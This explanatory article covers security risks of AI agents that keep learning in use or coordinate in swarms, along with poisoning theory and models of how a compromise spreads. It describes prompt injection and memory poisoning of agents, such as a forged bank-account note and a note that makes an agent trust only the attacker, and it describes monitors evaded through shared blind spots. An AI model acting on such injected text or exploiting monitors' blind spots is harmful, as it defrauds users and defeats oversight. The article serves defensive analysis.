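# Security risks of AI agents that learn online or coordinate in large swarms

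## How continued learning and large groups change the security of an agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can open a mailbox, search the web and run code until it has booked a trip or fixed a bug. Research on agent security is young, and most of it deals with a single agent whose behaviour doesn't change over time. Companies increasingly run agents that don't fit this description. Some agents keep part of what they learn from each task and use it in the next. Others work in *swarms*, meaning many agents running at once that can affect one another through messages or a shared environment.

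An agent can keep what it learns in three places. The *weights* are the numerical parameters of the language model, and only training changes them. *Memory* is text that the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones, such as a note that its user prefers morning trains. A *skill* is a saved procedure or piece of code that the agent can reuse, such as a script that turns receipts into an expense claim. Agents do not automatically keep what they learn. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session on the company's platform for running agents starts with a fresh context by default, and that whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends unless the developer attaches a memory store. A *static agent* has the same weights, memory and skills at the start of every session.

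Suppose an assistant manages its owner's email, and a stranger sends a message with a line asking the assistant to forward last month's invoices. The model receives its owner's wishes and the stranger's message as one stream of text, so it may act on the line as though the owner had written it. This is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If the assistant is static, the injected text stops affecting it when the session ends, though any invoices already sent can't be recovered.

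Now suppose the email contains no order, only the false claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant saves the claim in a note and, a month later, pays the wrong account in a session with no hostile input. This is *poisoning*, in which an attacker supplies false or chosen data to a learner so that it learns what the attacker wants. Injection and poisoning often go together, since an injected instruction can make the agent save the false note. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from OWASP, a non-profit group that catalogues software risks, describes a real flaw in a coding assistant through which one routine installation could shape the agent's behaviour across sessions, projects and reboots.

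### What a test of one static agent takes for granted

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual testing procedure. A government institute receives a model from its developer, tests it and reports on its abilities and risks, and the developer then decides whether to release it. The report is useful because the released model is the same one the institute tested. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues call the underlying property temporal and user invariance, meaning that the same input produces the same distribution of outputs regardless of who sends it or when. They add that the monitors that watch an agent after release rely on the same assumption, because developers calibrate them on the version they released.

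Security work on static agents leans on three further assumptions. Learning and swarms damage them in different places.

| Assumption | An agent that learns online | A swarm of static agents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that runs is the agent that testers saw | Fails: use changes the agent after the test | Holds for each member; says little about the group if testers saw members only singly |
| A reset removes a compromise | Fails if the compromise sits in memory, skills or weights | Holds only if operators reset every agent and clean the shared environment together |
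| Testers can list the entry points | Weakens as the agent adds tools and memories | Weakens: every other agent is now an entry point |
| One compromise affects one agent | Holds while each agent keeps its own store | Fails |

The damage from a lone learner stays with that learner, and an operator can switch off a static swarm and restart it clean. An operator loses both fallbacks by letting a swarm learn through a *shared store*, which is a memory, skill library, message board or set of weights that several agents read and write.

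*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between static and *self-evolving* agents along seven dimensions. In a self-evolving agent, attacks survive from one cycle to the next instead of ending with the session. New weaknesses arise in use, whereas a static agent's weaknesses date from before release. The agent generates its own training signal rather than learning from data its developer chose. Its list of interfaces grows, while a static agent has few enough to enumerate. Exploits can reinforce themselves instead of having a single effect. Any component can change, so defenders lose the fixed point that a static agent's weights and tools give them to check against. Compromise also spreads through shared knowledge, whereas an attacker has to compromise static agents one at a time. The paper concludes that someone with an ordinary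 user's access, who gets one poisoned input saved, can cause the kind of lasting corruption that used to require tampering with the software before delivery.

The right-hand side of that comparison describes an extreme, though. A defender has nothing fixed to compare an agent with if it can rewrite its own safety checks, but an assistant that only saves notes still has unchanged weights and permissions set by its developer. Whether an exploit compounds depends on the particular loop through which the agent learns, so having a memory file doesn't by itself mean that exploits will compound.

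### How an agent changes from one step to the next

Lin and colleagues write the change as a rule:

θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, τₜ, rₜ)

Here θₜ is the agent's state at step t, which includes the model's weights, its memory and other saved text, its tools and skills, and the configuration that connects them. The trajectory τₜ is the record of what the agent observed and did during the step, and the results. The feedback rₜ may be a numerical score, a written criticism or the outcome of the task. The function f turns these three into the next state. A static agent is the special case in which every session starts from the original state θ₀.

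In the bank-account example, the attacker changes θ indirectly, by writing a small piece of τ that the agent's own update rule then processes. Someone who can also influence r, for instance by rating the agent's work, can affect the update that way too. In a swarm, one agent's trajectory contains the output of others, so its next state depends on theirs. Some experimental agents can edit their own update procedure, so the rule f can also be partly inside θ.

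*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) breaks f into three stages. First, the agent turns its experience and feedback into a set of candidate changes. It then selects one or none, based on each change's estimated usefulness and any authorisation check that exists. Finally, it commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the change. This breakdown shows where a defender could intervene. It also isolates a mistake that can happen without an attacker, in which the agent treats evidence that a change works as permission to apply it elsewhere. For example, a shortcut that saved time in a test project may be harmless there but disastrous when applied to customer records.

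Sources disagree about what counts as learning. Lin and colleagues require that some signal of success guides the changes, that the changes outlast the session, and that the agent makes them without a person approving each one. This definition excludes an agent that simply appends everything to its memory. For security that seems too narrow, since the false bank account persists just as well in a memory that keeps everything as in a selective one. The wider sense of *online learning* is more useful here, covering any lasting change that an agent undergoes through use after release, whether in memory, skills or weights. In machine learning, AI Engineer explains, the term means only updating a model from examples as they arrive, singly or in small batches, while "continual learning" also covers periodic updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves continual learning for changes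 to the weights, while Pacchiardi and colleagues also count saved text and even what accumulates within one session.

### Inspecting and undoing what an agent has learned

Memory is the easiest of the three to examine because it is text. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a system that stores memories as files, logs which agent and session each one came from, and lets developers return to an earlier version. But reading a note does not reveal that it is false, since a forged account number looks much like a genuine one. Deleting the note may also come too late if the agent has already used it to write a summary or a procedure. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair material derived from a false note.

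A skill is harder to judge because a reviewer has to work out what the code will do when it runs. Lin and colleagues point out that a tool the agent wrote for itself has no outside audit trail. They also expect the agent to keep selecting a dangerous tool once it has proved useful. An operator can still delete a skill as easily as a file, if someone knows which one to delete and what else calls it.

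When an agent learns by updating its weights, training spreads each lesson across a vast set of numbers that also hold everything else the model can do, including its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that "safety weights" are not separate from the rest, and that no reliable method exists for removing one harmful pattern. An operator who has kept an earlier copy of the weights can restore it, but this discards every good lesson learned since and works only if the operator can tell when the poisoning began.

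### Kinds of group

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a *multi-agent system* as any network of at least two autonomous AI agents that make their own decisions, possibly using private information, and interact directly or by changing a shared environment. Two calendar assistants arranging a lunch would qualify. The paper defines *multi-agent security* as the study of threats that arise or grow through such interaction. The field also covers defences against those threats, trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of safe protocols, and how groups of agents interact with people and institutions.

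The central claim of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues is *non-composition*, meaning that a group of agents can lack a safety property that each member has. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while a second can send email but cannot see the records. Each passes a test for leaks, but the pair can leak the records if they can message each other. The researchers say that many of the threats on their wider list are made possible by the structure of these systems but are "not yet widely observed".

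The word "swarm" often implies a common purpose, and CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* defines it that way. The wider sense doesn't require one, because agents can harm one another without it, as rival trading agents in one market might. The *topology*, the pattern of who can communicate with whom, matters more than purpose.

In the most familiar arrangement, a lead agent, or orchestrator, splits a job into parts, hands them to workers and collects the results. The lead is the obvious target, and a compromised worker can reach it by reporting back. Real systems seldom route all communication through the lead. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a version in which workers run in parallel on a shared filesystem, so they can reach one another without going through the lead. A group of peers has no lead. Its members post messages, pick up tasks and leave notes for whoever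 comes next, so an overseer can't watch the whole group through any single agent.

Other agents only share an environment. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, editing the same repository. Each copy reads what others have written, even if they never exchange messages. This form is easy to overlook because the people who start the agents may not think of them as a group.

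Two concepts describe how badly a group of agents can fail. The *reproduction number*, a term from the study of epidemics, is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. If it is above one, an outbreak tends to grow. *Correlated failure* is the failure of many agents at once because they share a model, a context or an input. It can happen without any agent infecting another, and large groups of copies of one model are prone to it because they have so much in common.

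### How much of this is in use

Memory is the most widely deployed form of continued learning. OpenAI says its first background system for curating ChatGPT's memories from chat history dates from April 2025. The Decoder reported that an expanded version went first to paying users in the United States in 2026, with free users to follow. ChatGPT is barely an agent in ordinary conversation, but its memory works the same way as an agent's. Anthropic's memory for agents entered public beta in spring 2026, with Netflix and the retailer Rakuten among its named users. Anthropic's announcement includes Rakuten's figure of 97% fewer first-pass errors but does not explain how it was measured.

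Skills exist in huge numbers. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) started from 133,149 public skills by 8,808 publishers on a single marketplace, of which 58,311 survived filters that included at least ten downloads a week. *SkillsVote* (2026) collected on the order of a million skills, but according to the paper, a skill's popularity is not evidence of how it performs when it runs. Downloading someone else's skill is also closer to installing an app than to learning. Some agents do write their own skills. The best documented is probably Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*, an open-source agent that creates skills from experience and improves them in use. All 40 of the attacks that Lin and colleagues tried on it left something lasting behind. Amplifying's *Hermes Agent*, a page from a site that tracks coding agents, ranks it first among coding apps by the volume of text it sends through OpenRouter,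 a service that passes requests to models, but finds no detectable work by it on public GitHub. Both findings can be true, but it is hard to tell from them what people use the agent for.

An agent that has a memory does not necessarily learn well from it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared dedicated memory systems with simply leaving earlier material in the model's context, and the simpler method performed better. The agents it tested often failed to reuse what they had learned, which might also weaken the effect of a poisoned lesson. They also tended to overfit to whatever they had just seen, which might strengthen the effect of a recent one.

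Learning in the weights is much rarer. As of October 2026, Chen and colleagues describe the parameters of deployed language models as typically fixed. *Position* (2026) finds that most deployed reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, also trains the system first and then freezes it. The clearest exception is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with its Composer model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. It does this as often as every five hours. Cursor had already done the same with its code-completion model, which handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor called the approach unusual and said that most other providers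 release a new model only every few months.

Static testing still partly applies to Cursor, because users get a version that has passed tests and does not change until the next one replaces it. But the tests have to catch anything harmful the model learned from the last batch of users within a five-hour cycle. Jackson and colleagues describe checks for "significant regressions" but do not mention any for poisoning. Their report is also a company's account of its own product.

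Public evidence about swarms is even thinner. Systems in which an orchestrator directs worker agents are ordinary commercial products. Epoch AI listed several in August 2025, and Anthropic released its version in public beta in May 2026. Netflix uses Anthropic's version to analyse logs from hundreds of software builds in parallel batches, but Anthropic does not say how many agents are involved. The best-known large group of peer agents is the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that CBS News describes in connection with the attack on the AI company Hugging Face. That group came out of a test and was never a product. Agents that only share an environment are even harder to count, because no single operator sees them all.

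One kind of product already combines continued learning with groups of agents. Several agents can read and write the same Anthropic memory store at once, and in May 2026 the company added a process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions, looks for patterns across agents and rewrites their shared memory. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the purpose is to let all the agents retain the most important memories. Developers can review the changes first or have them applied automatically. Dreaming launched as a research preview, available on request. The only customer Anthropic named as using it at launch was Harvey, a legal software company, whose agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in Harvey's own tests.

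## What mathematics shows about attacks on a system that keeps learning

An experiment tests only the attacks that someone thought to try, whereas a theorem covers every attacker who fits its assumptions. For this reason, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) argues that experiments alone can't establish security. However, the theorems below concern learners far simpler than a language model, some of which store only a single number. For these simple learners, the theorems show fairly exactly how much influence an attacker gains from a given amount of control.

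### A running estimate under attack

Take a learner that keeps one number θ, its estimate of some average, and corrects it slightly with every input z:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η)θₜ + ηzₜ

The estimate moves a fraction η, called the *learning rate*, of the way towards each new input. Honest inputs average 0. An attacker supplies a random 5% of the inputs and always sets them to 10. The average input is then 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the estimate settles around 0.5.

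The learning rate η determines how quickly the estimate shifts during the attack and how quickly it returns afterward, but it does not appear in that sum. With η = 0.01, each honest input after the attack removes about 1% of the remaining shift, so half of the original shift is gone after 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5.

| Learning rate η | Shift caused by one input of 10 | Settled shift at a 5% share | Steps until half the shift is gone |
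|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 693 |

A single bad input moves a slow learner much less than a fast one, but a persistent attacker eventually moves it just as far, and it then takes a hundred times as long as the fast learner to recover. It is equally slow to follow genuine changes in the average, and following them is usually the reason for learning online.

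Limiting the size of inputs works much better. If honest inputs lie between −1 and 1, the learner can *clip* any input outside that range to the nearest limit, so that a 10 counts as a 1. The settled shift falls to 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The attacker would need to control half of all inputs to bring it back to 0.5.

This calculation assumes that the attacker's inputs arrive at random moments. Suppose instead that the attacker sends 50 of the next 1,000 inputs, still a 5% share, one after another. With η = 0.01, the estimate rises to about 3.95 without clipping and 0.4 with it, roughly eight times the settled shift in each case. The effect fades, but that helps little if the learner makes an important decision at the peak.

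Clipping also requires a fixed definition of normal input, and many learners have to work out what is normal as they go. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that learns the centre of normal network traffic and accepts an input only if it lies within a fixed radius of the current centre. An attacker can send inputs at the edge of the accepted region, wait for the centre to move, and repeat the process at the new edge. If the detector weighs all its past data equally, the number of inputs the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the centre has to move. Starting from 100 honest points, an attacker who controls all the new traffic needs at least 14,741 inputs to move the centre five radii. If the detector instead keeps a fixed window of 100 points so that it can follow changes in traffic, 500 inputs are enough to move the centre that far.

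The result changes a great deal when the attacker controls only a limited share of the inputs. Kloft and Laskov prove that an attacker with a share ν of the inputs can shift the detector's centre by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii on average. This limit is 0.053 radii at a 5% share, hardly more than with fixed clipping. It rises to one radius at 50% and nine at 90%. The proof assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest inputs even after its centre has moved, which they call artificial. They later drop this assumption and add another safeguard, under which the detector stops learning if it starts to reject too much honest traffic.

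### Attackers who watch and plan

An attacker who wants the running estimate as high as possible gains nothing from observing it, because the largest permitted input is always the best one. Observation helps when large changes are penalised and the attacker wants to hold the learner at a particular point. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a control problem, like keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature. At each step, the attacker sees a genuine input and passes on an altered version. The penalty for that step is the size of the alteration plus a measure of how far the learner is from the attacker's target. The attacker tries to minimise the total penalty over time, with each later step counting slightly less.

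The attacker knows the learner's update rule and starting state but not the future inputs or their distribution. So the attacker estimates the distribution from past inputs, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and plans again. Zhang and colleagues prove that the extra cost of using an estimate instead of the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs observed. The theorem assumes bounded costs and a finite set of possible inputs.

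The bound is very loose, though. At the discount factor used in the experiments (0.99) and 95% confidence, the attacker must see about 100,000 inputs before the bound drops below the largest possible total cost, even if only two different inputs exist. The experiments are better evidence that planning works. In a small clustering task with η = 0.01, the attacker's total cost over 500 steps was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 with a greedy attack that considered only the current step, and 1,265 with planning. A hypothetical attacker who knew every future input had a total cost of 1,256.

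The planned attack made large alterations early because small ones could then maintain their effect. For the running estimate with η = 0.01 and no clipping, a single input of 50 moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5, and inputs averaging 0.5 then hold it there. A greedy attacker never makes the large first alteration. But Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter every input, which is far more control than a 5% share.

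*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) restores a limit on long-run damage by restricting the attacker. The attacker sees everything the learner does and adapts to it, but supplies each input only with a fixed probability and must choose it from a bounded set. For averages and linear classifiers, the paper shows how to compute an upper limit on the damage, called a *certificate*. In tests on simple image classification with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack tried did less damage than the certificate allowed. Designers can also use certificates to choose the learner's settings, since a poor choice leaves it much more exposed.

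Regularisation, one of the defences they analyse, pulls the learner back towards zero at every step. In the running example, a pull as strong as that of the data would halve the attacker's shift from 0.5 to 0.25. It would also halve the estimate of any genuine average, so a designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection that may never be needed.

### Poisoning the rewards of a learner that makes choices

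Many learners also choose what to try next. In a *bandit* problem, the learner has K options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. It picks one arm per round and sees only that arm's reward, as when a website picks an advertisement and finds out whether the visitor clicks. *Regret* is the total reward from always picking the best arm minus the total reward from the arms the learner picked. If a learner picks at random, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. When nobody tampers with the rewards, a good algorithm's regret grows only like log T, because it picks inferior arms less and less often.

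That efficiency lets an attacker control them by changing few rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the learner picked and the resulting reward, and can change the reward before the learner sees it. The attacker wants the learner to pick one particular inferior arm almost always. Whenever the learner tries a different arm, the attacker lowers the reward enough to make that arm look worse than the target. The learner then treats the target as the best arm and tries the others only about log T times over T rounds, so the attacker has to change rewards only on those tries.

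Jun and colleagues prove this for two standard algorithms, ε-greedy and UCB (upper confidence bound). ε-greedy usually picks the arm with the best record but occasionally picks at random, while UCB gives a bonus to arms it has seldom tried. For both, the attacker's total change to the rewards grows like log T, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise and on the gaps between the arms. Going from ten thousand rounds to a hundred million only doubles the logarithm. In a simulation with two arms, ε-greedy picked the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change needed against UCB to the order of √(log T) and gives the first proof of a minimum change that any attacker must make.

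Jun and colleagues assume in their proofs that the attacker can change a reward by any amount. This assumption fails when the reward is a click, which is either 0 or 1, and they note that bounded rewards need a new analysis.

### Algorithms that tolerate corruption

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study the problem from the defender's side. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker must choose each round's false rewards before knowing which arm the learner will draw. They measure the attack by the total corruption C, the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. A C of 100 could mean 100 rounds with a change of 1 or 1,000 rounds with a change of 0.1.

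Ordinary algorithms do badly here because they rely too heavily on early results. An algorithm that eliminates arms once they look inferior can permanently discard the best one after about log T corrupted rounds at the start. Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of such an algorithm in parallel. The fast copies handle most rounds and eliminate arms early. The slow copies handle few rounds, so they receive little of the corruption, and when one eliminates an arm, the faster copies must drop it too. The method works without knowledge of C in advance. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most the sum of (KC + 1)/Δ over all inferior arms, where Δ is the gap between each arm's average reward and the best arm's.

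Some damage is provably unavoidable for any algorithm whose regret grows only like log T on honest data. Some attacks with total corruption C will cause such an algorithm regret proportional to C, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removes the multiplication by 1/Δ. Its bound is KC plus the ordinary regret, again leaving out constants and logarithms. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and a C of 100, the part of the bound due to corruption falls from 2,000 to 200. The algorithm works in epochs of increasing length, bases each epoch's choices only on the previous epoch, and keeps giving poor arms a few tries instead of eliminating them permanently. The constants are large, however. For two arms, a million rounds and 95% confidence, the first epoch lasts about 18,000 rounds, during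 which the learner tries both arms equally. Researchers have since extended corruption-robust learning to several other settings, and *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists work on learners that compare arms in pairs and on groups of learners that communicate.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attack can succeed with a budget of only log T, even though these algorithms tolerate much more, because the budget needed depends on when the attacker acts. A learner that picks at random can hide its next move from an attacker who has to commit beforehand, but not from one who sees the choice first. For the attacker who sees the choice, the paper restates an earlier result that if an algorithm has regret R on honest data, a budget of the order of R is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T. An algorithm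 that does better on honest data can therefore be ruined with a smaller budget. The paper also presents algorithms that withstand this attacker, but their guarantees worsen faster as the attack grows. If the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget C, the damage in the paper's bound grows with C² instead of C.

The realistic attack model depends on what the attacker can access. Someone who can edit every user's feedback before it reaches the learner resembles the attacker studied by Jun and colleagues, who needs to alter feedback only when the learner picks an arm other than the one the attacker wants. Someone who runs fake users controls only those users' sessions and must spend effort on each one, whichever arm the learner picks. The total corruption C is a fair measure of this second attacker's effort.

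### One attacker with many accounts

Operators often limit how much any one user can influence a system. But the theorems are stated in terms of inputs, so 50 false inputs have the same effect on the estimate whether they came from one person or 50 people.

Suppose 950 honest users each send one rating a week, and the learner clips ratings to the range from −1 to 1. An attacker with one account that also sends one rating a week supplies about 0.1% of the inputs and shifts the estimate by 0.001. With 50 such accounts, the attacker supplies 5% of the inputs and shifts the estimate by 0.05, although no account has done anything unusual. If each account is allowed one rating a day and the attacker uses the full allowance, the 50 accounts send 350 ratings a week against 950 honest ones, which raises the attacker's share to 27% and the shift to 0.27.

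Tightening the limit to one a week undoes the second gain but not the first. Tightening it further restricts honest users and false accounts equally, so the attacker's share stays at 5%. In effect, the limit makes an attack cost the number of accounts needed times the price of each. It may be a good defence where an account requires a verified identity, but a poor one where an email address is enough. Lykouris and colleagues are motivated partly by click fraud, in which networks of automated programs pose as users. One trick is to search until a competitor's advertisement appears and then not click on it, which makes it seem unpopular.

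A cap on the combined weight of all new accounts would limit the total directly, but would also ignore many genuine newcomers. Robust averaging across many learners discards outlying contributions, but it is vulnerable to the same attack if one person can create enough of the contributors.

### What does not carry over to language-model agents

Bose and colleagues cite language models trained on feedback from untrusted users as a reason for their work, but leave deep learning to future research. Their results are even further from covering an agent that learns by saving text.

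Text has no numeric range to clip, and a length limit wouldn't help much, since a forged account number is as short as a real one. In the running estimate, a single input can move the result by at most η times its distance from the current value, and its effect fades as later honest inputs arrive. But when the agent reads the false note about a supplier's bank account, that note alone determines where the payment goes. Its effect doesn't fade either, because correct notes about other suppliers don't counteract it. The theory fits learning in the weights better, at least where the rewards are numbers that a developer can clip, as they could be for a model like Cursor's. Even then, none of these theorems limits how much a bounded reward can change a large network's behaviour.

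The guarantees also require a known loss function. Calculating C requires knowing what the reward would have been without the attack. The reward is clear enough when it is a click, but a legal draft or a research plan may have no agreed score. An attacker doesn't need an agreed score, only a goal of their own. One of the two attack methods that Zhang and colleagues tested learns by trial and error and doesn't require a formula for the victim's update rule. They tested it only on simple models with at most 30 input features, but the attacks still seem more likely than the guarantees to carry over to agents.

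The most serious difference is that an attacker can write instructions as well as data. In all of these theorems, the attacker cannot change the update rule. But the text an agent saves can change how it treats what it reads later. Suppose a poisoned note persuades the agent to believe the attacker and ignore corrections from anyone else. In the running example, that would set η to 1 for the attacker's inputs and to 0 for all others. The estimate would jump to 10 at the attacker's next input and stay there, however small the attacker's share of the inputs.

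## What mathematics shows about groups with faulty, infected or identical members

The honest members of a group can outvote or correct a bad one, a defense that a single learner lacks. The theorems about single learners assume a limit on the attacker's share of the inputs, and the classic theorems about groups assume a limit on the number of bad members. Whether a group of agents stays within that limit depends largely on whether its members go wrong separately or together.

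### Agreement when some members lie

Suppose several computers must all make the same decision, such as whether to release a payment, but some are faulty and may send conflicting messages to the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves that if messages are unsigned, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to tolerate m faulty ones. A group of four can tolerate one faulty member, and a group of ten can tolerate three.

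Three members can't reliably agree on an order if even one of them is faulty. Suppose A leads and tells B "pay", but C reports that A said "don't pay". Either A gave them different orders or C is lying, and B can't tell which. With a fourth member, D, each follower can compare three versions of the order, one from A and two relayed by the other followers, and follow the majority. If one follower lies, each honest follower has two true versions and one false one. If A lies, all the followers are honest, so they get the same three versions and make the same decision.

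The proof assumes that every message arrives and that the receiver knows who sent it. If members can also sign messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the honest members can agree no matter how many others lie. Software could give each agent its own signing key, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that most deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a person or a service. A receiver then can't always tell which agent sent a message.

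Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. Suppose the leader is honest but has read the forged note about a supplier's bank account. The procedure works as designed, and all ten agents agree to pay the attacker.

The larger problem for agents is that a group of ten can tolerate only three faulty members. If all ten are copies of one model and read the same malicious web page, the page might compromise all of them at once. A group of a hundred copies could tolerate 33 faulty members, but it would be no safer against that page.

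### Averaging updates from many learners

Agents that learn by updating their weights can pool what they learn. Each copy sends a numerical update to a server, which averages the updates. Suppose seven honest learners send updates close to 1 and three attackers send 50. The average is about 15.7, but the median is still close to 1. So is the *trimmed mean*, which here discards the three highest and three lowest updates and averages the other four. With at most three attackers, this trimmed mean always lies within the range of the honest updates.

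Attackers can still shift the trimmed mean by sending values within that range. If the seven honest updates are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and the attackers all send 1.5, the trimmed mean rises from 1 to 1.25. Attackers can shift it further when the range is wider, as it will be if the learners serve very different users. Trimming also discards true but unusual lessons, such as those of the only copy that works in a hospital.

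Both methods fail once attackers control more than half of the learners. They also fail if every copy receives the same poisoned text, even when no attacker controls any of the learners. All ten then send the same wrong update, so that update is the median and there is no outlier to discard.

### Reviewers with a shared blind spot

Agents that share notes or code can't combine them by taking a median, so they have to rely on votes or reviews. Suppose five agents review each change to a program, and each misses a fault 10% of the time. If they miss faults independently, all five miss the same fault with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases.

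Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from one blind spot that all five share. The blind spot covers 5% of faults, so all five reviewers miss about one fault in 20. That is 5,000 times as often as before, although each reviewer is just as accurate as before.

| Part of each reviewer's misses that is shared | All of 2 reviewers miss | All of 5 miss | All of 10 miss |
|---|---|---|---|
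| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| A tenth | 1 in 55 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Half | 1 in 19 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |

Extra reviewers soon stop helping if they all share a blind spot. Ten reviewers who share half their misses catch barely more faults than two. Replacing one of the ten with a reviewer who lacks the blind spot, and who independently misses 10% of the faults within it, would cut the share of faults that everyone misses from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 200.

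Even 1 in 20 is too optimistic if someone is looking for the blind spot, because the figure describes accidental faults. An attacker who finds a type of fault that the reviewers miss can use it every time. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that the monitor should always be a different model from the one it monitors, ideally from a different family. He says that using a different model is already usual but using a different family is rarer. How much a different family helps depends on how similar the families' mistakes are, which only experiments can determine.

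### How a compromise spreads

In the cases so far, the bad members were bad from the start. If agents can also compromise one another, the number of bad members grows, and a group that began with few enough to tolerate can end up with too many.

In the simplest model of an epidemic, the reproduction number is a product:

R = c × p × D

Here c is the number of other agents that a compromised agent meets per session, p is the probability that each of them adopts the harmful message, and D is the number of sessions for which an agent stays compromised. If static agents each meet 8 others per session, with p = 0.1 and D = 1, then R = 8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. The first case leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first.

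If the agents save the message in memory and stay compromised for five sessions, R rises to 4. The fifth round of transmission alone would then produce 4⁵ = 1,024 new cases on average, if the group is large enough. Only about 2% of outbreaks would end early by chance, for example because the first agent fails to pass the message on. With these contacts and probabilities, R exceeds 1 when agents stay compromised for more than 1.25 sessions on average. A test of the same agents without memory would produce only small outbreaks that end by themselves.

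Adding members raises R when they all read the same store, but not when each agent still meets eight others. If 100 agents share a store, a harmful note by one of them reaches the 99 others, and about 10 adopt it in the first session. If the note stays for five sessions, each reader has a 41% chance of adopting it at some point, so one note compromises about 40 agents. Learning gives the note more time to do harm, and a larger group gives it more readers, so the two effects multiply.

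Operators can reduce any of the three factors. To bring R from 4 to below 1, they could clear memory after every session, limit each agent to fewer than two contacts, or make more than three-quarters of the agents immune. Each measure has a drawback, because the same contacts and memories also carry useful lessons.

The formula is only a rough guide to real agents, and it can overstate or understate the spread. It overstates the spread if an agent keeps meeting the same eight agents, because some later attempts reach agents that are already compromised. Five sessions with the same eight produce about 3.3 cases instead of 4. Messages can also degrade as agents rewrite them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to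 below 60% by the eighth rewrite. A harmful message may lose its effect in the same way, but not if agents copy it word for word.

Treating each exposure as an independent chance event is a more dangerous error. Suppose a tenth of harmful messages persuade every copy of a model and the rest persuade none. The average p is still 0.1 and the average R is still 0.8, so the group looks safe. Yet each message that persuades has an R of 8 and can reach almost the whole group, and an attacker only has to keep trying until one works. Testers therefore need to report how much p varies between messages as well as its average.

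Correlated failures can occur without spreading from one agent to another. Anderson gives the example of a shared code repository that could trigger the same misbehaviour in many of the agents that read it. In that case R can be 0, and cutting the connections between agents won't help.

### A few highly connected members

The average number of contacts can be misleading too. If 990 of 1,000 agents have 4 contacts each and the other 10 have 400 each, the average is still about 8, and with p = 0.1 and D = 1 the simple formula gives an R of about 0.8. But the ten hubs account for half of all connections, so about half of all transmissions reach a hub, which can then pass the message to 400 others.

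The calculation should use the average number of contacts of an agent reached by following a connection. This equals the average of the squared number of contacts divided by the average number of contacts, or ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩. Here it is about 203, so R is about 20.

*Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) models infections in networks where the number of contacts varies enormously between members, as it does on the internet. Computers in the model can be reinfected after recovering. An infection normally dies out if its transmission rate is below an *epidemic threshold*. In these networks, the threshold shrinks towards zero as the network grows, because the average squared number of contacts grows without limit. In an infinite network, even a weakly contagious infection can therefore persist. Real networks are finite and have some threshold, but it may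 be too low to offer much protection.

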